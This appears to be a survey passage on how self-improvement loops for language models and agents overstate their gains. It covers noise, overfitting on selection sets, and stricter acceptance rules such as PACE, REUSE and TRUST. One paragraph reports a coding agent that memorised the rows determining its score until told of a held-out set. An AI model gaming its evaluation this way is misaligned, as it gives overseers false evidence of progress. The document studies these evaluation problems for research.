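Other loops change a model's weights by training it on its own answers. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) checked claims about which problems a model becomes able or unable to solve after such training. They gave an unchanged copy of Qwen3-8B the same tests as the trained versions, so any change in the copy's results had to be measurement error.

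When the copy answered 200 mathematics problems at temperature zero, once in each of two tests, it seemed to have learned 6 problems and forgotten 9. Most of these apparent changes occurred because the server processed many requests together. In a separate check, sending requests one at a time reduced the number of changed verdicts from 16 to 4. With 128 answers per problem and a threshold for counting a change, the copy appeared to forget one problem and learn none.

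Claims that a model has learned something new are especially sensitive to noise. A common measure counts a problem as newly learned if the original model failed all 128 attempts and the trained model succeeded at least once. By this measure, an unchanged copy of the original model counted as having learned 7 of 25 competition problems. Such results are expected even without training, because a model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average has a 53% chance of failing 128 times in a row and a 47% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 128.

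This measure averaged 18% and reached 36% across 110 comparisons of the unchanged model with itself. Self-trained models scored between 17% and 36%, so their scores are not evidence of learning. Models trained on answers from a stronger model scored 55% to 67%.

Xu and colleagues then pooled eleven tests of the original model, totalling 1,408 attempts per problem, and compared each trained model with that baseline. Of 22 problems that the original had solved at most five times, training on the stronger model's answers improved 8 to 11, and self-training improved at most 2, so the audit could detect real gains. It also confirmed real losses among 1,163 problems of middling difficulty. After either kind of training, the model failed 88 to 106 of these that it had solved before, compared with 8 for the unchanged copy.

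Repeating the evaluation would not have removed one of their errors. A fixed limit on answer length made training on the stronger model's answers look like the most destructive method, although it was the most effective. Training had changed the model's style, and the limit cut off answers that it would otherwise have completed.

### Loops that add noise of their own

Some agents improve by noting what seemed to work after each task and consulting those notes on later tasks. A lucky or unlucky early task can then affect everything that follows. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, ran two such methods three times each on three sets of web-browsing tasks.

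In 17 of 24 comparisons, the agents' scores varied more between runs when they had notes than when they didn't. They varied less in 5 and equally in 2. On one group of 180 tasks, the gap between the best and worst run grew from 4.4 to 7.8 points with notes. A standard deviation from three runs is very imprecise, and both methods were compared with the same baseline runs, so the general pattern is more reliable than any single figure.

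The average gains were small. On WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks, the better method gained 1.5 points, too little to distinguish from zero with three runs. The gain also depended on the order of the tasks, which happened to run roughly from easy to hard. With the tasks shuffled, the same method lost 4.5 points.

Grading error can't explain this failure to progress, because Ye and colleagues gave the agents the benchmark's own verdict on each task. The agents' notes were often wrong. For example, agents that could only use a browser kept advising themselves to call a website's programming interface. Clearer information about the tasks and the environment recovered 31% of the loss from shuffling.

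Some loops are less erratic. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) had an agent work on scientific machine-learning problems and repeated six of them three more times. Gains from engineering, such as a stronger base network, were similar in size in every run, while gains that depended on a new scientific insight varied more.

### Held-out tasks and equal budgets

A loop can also improve on its selection tasks without improving on others. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, studied loops that rewrite an agent's harness, which is the prompts, tools and control code around its model. They ran the loop on 45 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, picked the harness that performed best on 10 others, and tested it on the remaining 34. The average success rate across three models on those 34 tasks was 63.2% both before and after the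 loop.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, meaning the edits suited only the tasks the loop had seen. Noise may also have contributed. With ten validation tasks, one lucky success raises a harness's score by ten points, so the loop could have found a better harness and failed to pick it. The test was too small to rule out a gain of a few points.

They also compared evolving the harness with spending the same computing budget on repeated attempts. When the loop evolved and tested its harness on the full set of tasks, using their unit tests as feedback, the success rate on a single attempt rose from 67.6% to 69.7%. Making five attempts with the original harness and keeping one that passed the tests solved 82.0% of tasks. This method needs unit tests for every new task, whereas a better harness would not. Repeated attempts still did better without unit tests, solving 72.3% when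 the model chose among its own five attempts, compared with 67.4% for the evolved harness.

The same researchers found large real gains in games. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover, rewriting the harness during play raised Claude Opus 4.8's average score from 43.3 to 77.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 21.1 to 38.2. The lower scores come from runs with the same number of moves and a fixed harness. The agents wrote tools for tasks such as comparing successive screens. Games give detailed feedback throughout, and these left plenty of room to improve. The aim also differed, since each harness had to work only for the game it was written for, so fitting that game closely was the purpose rather than an error.

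When the aim is a general method, fitting the evaluation data closely can turn into memorising it. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), agents built software to analyse recordings of Quran recitation, and one of them memorised the rows that determined its score. Scoring its program repeatedly on those rows would have given the same excellent result each time. After the instructions mentioned a held-out set, the agent stopped memorising and lost its large lead over its rival.

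### What it costs to check a gain

A small set of untouched items is enough to remove the average overstatement. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and the version reached after 19 rounds on 64 such items. For loops with 16 selection items, this takes 128 extra answers, a tenth of what the loop uses to score its candidates. They compared the result with two estimates that need no extra answers. The average real gain in these runs was 6.2 points:

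| Estimate of the gain | Average error | Typical size of error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| The loop's own scores | +10.8 | 15.5 |
| The loop's own scores, shrunk by their reliability | +0.7 | 10.7 |
| 64 untouched items | 0.0 | 5.7 |

The reliability correction worked on average but not for individual tasks. It removed too much of the reported gain on the question-type task, where the early gains were real, and too little on the other two tasks. It compares candidates with one another, so it can't detect luck that they all share on a reused set.

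Even the 64-item check has a typical error almost as large as the average gain, and distinguishing a gain of a few points from noise takes several hundred items. When researchers do report uncertainty, it can be wide. *Hyperagents* (2026), a study of agents that rewrite their own code, used validation items to select its best agents for grading mathematics. It reports their score on a separate test as 0.640, with an interval from 0.550 to 0.720.

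The extra check is less useful for loops that already select on 256 items. These loops' own scores had a typical error of 4.7 points, compared with 6.7 for a check on 64 untouched items. The loops' scores were still 1.8 points too high on average, a bias the check did not have, but they gave the better estimate for a single run.

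## Trials of stricter rules for accepting a change

Keep-if-better amounts to a very lenient significance test. A conventional test accepts a useless change at most 5% of the time. If a new version is exactly as good as the old one and both get fresh scores, keep-if-better accepts it almost half the time. A larger test set doesn't lower that rate, because it only makes ties rarer.

A loop repeats this test every round. Over 20 independent tests of useless changes, even a test with a 5% false-positive rate has a 64% chance of accepting at least one. Scientists who run many tests usually correct for this by requiring stronger evidence from each, but keep-if-better makes no correction. The loop also reuses the same items and writes new candidates in response to earlier results, so later candidates can overfit those items. Several papers from 2026 report trials of stricter rules.

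### A bet on each change

ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, proposes a rule that works like a series of bets. The loop runs the old and new versions on identical items, one item at a time, and ignores ties, where both are right or both are wrong. It starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 each time only the new version is right (a win) and by 0.5 each time only the old one is right (a loss). After $w$ wins and $l$ losses,

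$$\text{stake}=1.5^{w}\times0.5^{l}$$

The loop accepts the new version as soon as the stake reaches 20 and rejects it if the items run out first. Eight straight wins raise the stake to 25.6, which is enough, while seven raise it only to 17.1. With one loss the new version needs 10 wins, and with ten losses it needs 25.

If the new version is no better than the old one, a win is at most as likely as a loss, so the average stake can't rise above 1. If more than one useless change in 20 reached a stake of 20, those stakes alone would push the average above 1. The chance of accepting a useless change is therefore at most 5%, even though the loop checks the stake after every item. An ordinary 5% test loses its guarantee if someone checks it repeatedly and stops at the first good result.

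This guarantee applies to each candidate separately, so a run that tests 40 useless candidates could still accept two of them on average. It fails if the loop first picks the best of several candidates on the same items used for the test. The guarantee also covers only the grader's verdicts, so a change that exploits a fault in the grader will pass the test too.

The fixed bet is poorly suited to detecting small gains. Suppose two prompts give different results on 10% of items and the new one is truly 2 points better, so it wins 60% of the disagreements. Ten typical disagreements then multiply the stake by 1.5⁶ × 0.5⁴, or about 0.71. The stake can reach 20 only through early luck, which happens less than half the time even with unlimited items. The new prompt must win more than 63% of disagreements for the stake to grow in the long run. Smaller bets would lower this threshold but take longer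 to confirm large gains.

### Trials with and without a real improvement

ZayxShawn tested the rule on loops that edited the prompts of small Qwen2.5 models for school arithmetic. The loops used 40 items to make decisions, and ZayxShawn checked each accepted change on 120 others. In one set of runs, no large improvement was available and the models' answers varied from one attempt to the next:

| Model size | Changes accepted per run, keep-if-better | Share of these that were false | Change in accuracy, keep-if-better | Changes accepted per run, PACE |
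|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.7 | 82% | −4.9 points | 0.3 |
| 1.5 billion | 15.3 | 72% | −3.1 points | 0.3 |
| 3 billion | 13.3 | 100% | 0.0 points | 0.0 |

A change counts as false if accuracy on the 120 items did not rise, so some false changes had no effect. The largest model's loops accepted only false changes, but the model ended no worse than it began. The middle model's drop was well within the variation between its three runs. Two other statistical rules also accepted fewer than one change per run, so the benefit came from demanding more evidence, not from betting in particular.

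In another set of runs, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, and removing it was a large, real improvement. PACE accepted only that change. Keep-if-better accepted about three changes per run, of which 30% to 42% were false. Both rules gained 57 points with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. With the 3-billion-parameter model, PACE gained 74 points and keep-if-better gained 54, though ZayxShawn notes that the difference is within the noise of five runs.

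Gains of this size are easy to detect. When ZayxShawn planted a gain of about 18 points instead, PACE kept an average of 14 points and keep-if-better kept all 18.

### Stricter rules over whole runs

Hu and Tang included three stricter rules in their pre-registered experiments:

- The significance test accepts the best candidate only if its wins and losses against the current version pass a 5% test.
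- Select-then-confirm picks the best candidate on half of the items and accepts it only if it also beats the current version on the other half.
- The Bayesian rule uses the kind of threshold described earlier, with a prior from separate pilot runs.

With 16 selection items, the real gains after 20 rounds were as follows, in percentage points:

| Model and task | Keep-if-better | Significance test | Select-then-confirm | Bayesian rule |
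|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, question types | 13.7 | 6.3 | 15.8 | 12.4 |
| 7B, question types | 14.0 | 1.8 | 7.6 | 11.5 |
| 1.5B, bank messages | −0.6 | 0.0 | −2.3 | 0.5 |
| 1.5B, arithmetic | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.1 | −4.3 |

No rule reliably beat keep-if-better. Averaged over the four settings, the Bayesian rule ended 2.1 points behind it, and select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points behind it. Neither difference was statistically significant.

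The significance test fell short by 7.4 and 12.3 points on question types. With 16 items, a candidate needs at least five wins and no losses to pass, which is a measured gain of 31 points. Over 32 runs, the test accepted three changes, none harmful, while keep-if-better accepted 69, of which 19 were harmful. With 64 items, the shortfall shrank to 3.9 and 6.2 points.

PACE's published rule is stricter still, since it requires a lead of eight items, which is a measured gain of 50 points when there are 16 items. Hu and Tang did not test this rule over whole runs, but they tried a similar one with a variable bet in a few exploratory runs on question types. With 16 items, this variant accepted no changes, while keep-if-better gained 15.8 points. With 64 items, it accepted one change per run and gained 16.0 points, compared with 17.8 for keep-if-better.

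### When rejecting changes is expensive

The two papers tested loops that differed greatly in how many good changes were available. When there is almost nothing to gain, as in the first set of PACE runs, a rule that rejects everything does well. On question types, however, most first rewrites of the one-sentence instruction were improvements. In Hu and Tang's pilot runs with the smaller model, the average effect was +5.6 points for first rewrites and −9.4 for later ones. If each item contributes a variance of 0.1 and errors are independent, the Bayesian threshold with 16 items is about −5 points for first rewrites and +12 for later ones. The significance test requires at least 31 points in both cases.

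Whether items are reused also matters. When Hu and Tang replayed single decisions with 16 fresh items, 58% of the changes that keep-if-better accepted were harmful, and the rule lowered accuracy by an average of 0.47 points per decision. The Bayesian rule raised accuracy by an average of 0.28 points per decision, and PACE raised it by 0.02. In whole runs with reused items, 28% of the changes that keep-if-better accepted were harmful. The lower share may be partly due to lock-in, in which many bad changes fail to beat a current version with a lucky score, so a stricter rule has fewer errors left to prevent.

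The PACE experiments also reused their items, but the models' answers varied between attempts. PACE's procedure reruns the old version in every comparison. If the keep-if-better loops did the same, a lucky score would not have carried over to the next round, which could explain why they kept accepting changes.

Accepting a change that does nothing doesn't affect performance, but rejecting a change worth 10 points loses those points unless the loop finds a similar change later. The number of false acceptances is therefore a poor guide to how much progress a loop makes.

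### Controlling errors across a run

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents REUSE, which extends the guarantee to a whole run. With 95% probability, every change REUSE accepts during the run is a real improvement on the underlying tasks.

This assumes that the evaluation items are independent of everything that shaped the search at the start, and that the model writing the changes receives no information about those items except which candidates the loop accepted. Showing the model its mistakes on those items breaks the second assumption.

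When both assumptions hold, new candidates can depend on the evaluation items only through the history of decisions, and REUSE corrects for every possible history. Suppose each round has eight candidates and the loop has accepted two changes before round 10. These could have come in any of 36 pairs of rounds, with eight possible winners each time, giving 36 × 64 = 2,304 possible histories. REUSE divides its 5% error allowance among all such histories, rounds and candidates. Its formula requires a candidate to lead by about 3.2 standard errors in the first round and by about 6 in round 10 after two acceptances.

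Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on loops in which a language model revised a program that predicts forest type from map data. Each loop ran for 200 rounds with eight candidates per round. A separate set of 50,000 examples measured the real gains. With 2,000 evaluation items, the averages over 30 runs were:

| Rule | Real gain, in points | Changes accepted per run | False acceptances, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
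| Keep the best if it scores better | 7.04 | 13.0 | 75 |
| 5% test of each candidate | 6.45 | 6.4 | 4 |
| Same test, corrected for 1,600 comparisons | 2.35 | 1.3 | 0 |
| REUSE | 7.02 | 3.2 | 0 |

Keep-if-better made 75 false acceptances and REUSE made none, but they gained the same amount. The practical advantage of REUSE was a more accurate record. It overstated its final gain by 0.05 points, compared with 0.43 for keep-if-better.

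The comparison with the corrected test does not isolate the effect of the acceptance rule, because REUSE also built up drafts on 20,000 development examples before submitting them for a decision. The other rules did not do this, so only REUSE could combine several small gains into a single submission large enough to pass. The corrected test might have done much better with the same drafts. With 10,000 evaluation items, it gained 6.90 points even without them, close to the 7.19 points for REUSE.

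TRUST, the method in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026), has the less demanding aim of limiting the expected share of bad changes among all accepted changes. The formal guarantee was weak in the experiments, because the limit was 30% and a change counted as bad only if it lowered the true score by 10 points or more.

Like PACE, TRUST bets on each candidate, but it bets that the change does not lose 10 points or more, which is easier to show than an improvement. The required stake falls as the run accepts more changes. In a 30-round run that spreads its error budget evenly, the stake is 100 for the first acceptance, 50 for the second and 33 for the third. A language model also reads the record of earlier rounds and gives promising candidates a larger share of the budget. The guarantee holds even if the model misjudges them.

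TRUST relies on an assumed limit to the bias from reusing items. In the main experiments, this limit corresponds to 2 points on the difference between two versions' scores, and the paper gives no way to estimate the right value from data. On one task, 10% of accepted changes brought no improvement, and removing the correction for this bias raised that share to 23%.

The trials covered two sets of reading questions and one of programming problems, with two models, 200 validation tasks and 30 rounds. On average, 45.6% of the changes accepted by keep-if-better brought no improvement, compared with 2.8% for TRUST. Average real gains were closer, at 24.8 points for TRUST, 23.6 for keep-if-better and 22.4 for PACE. Keep-if-better gained more than TRUST in two of the six combinations of task and model. Two rules that limit the chance of even one false acceptance in a run accepted almost no changes.

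TRUST accepted only 11% to 21% of the candidates that were real improvements, compared with 38% to 60% for keep-if-better. A few large improvements probably accounted for most of the progress, so missing many smaller ones made little difference. With 200 validation tasks, a strict rule can still detect large improvements, which the significance test could rarely do with 16 items.

### Honest reports after the search

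A team can also keep its acceptance rule and correct the results it reports. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this called SIREN. After the search, the team freezes a shortlist of candidates and splits a pool of items that the search did not use into two parts, many times over. In each split, one part sets a weight for each candidate and the other supplies the scores for a weighted average. The final estimate is the average over all splits. A resampling procedure adds a confidence interval that covers the uncertainty in both the weights and the scores, without repeating the search.

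The estimate depends on how strongly the weights favour the best candidate. In the main experiments, the weights are proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$, with scores between 0 and 1. Two candidates that score 70% and 60% then get weights of 52.5% and 47.5%, for an estimate of about 65%. This is the expected performance if a team picks from the shortlist almost at random, not if it deploys the top scorer. SIREN has a setting that concentrates the weights on the best candidates, but the theory doesn't directly cover a rule that always picks the top one. The interval also treats the finished search as fixed, so it doesn't account for how much a new search might differ.

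For a single run, the fix that takes the least work is to score the first and last versions on items the loop never used. In Hu and Tang's loops with 16 selection items, scoring on 64 unused items cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points and removed the average overstatement. The error was 10.7 points with 16 unused items, 7.7 with 32 and 4.4 with 128.

Enlarging the selection set from 16 to 64 items takes about 3,840 extra answers, 30 times as many as the 64-item check. The loop's report is still off by 9.0 points with the larger set, although that set may also help the loop choose better changes. The check stays unbiased only while its items play no part in any decision. If a team dislikes the result, reruns the loop and keeps whichever version does best on the same 64 check items, those items have become another selection set.
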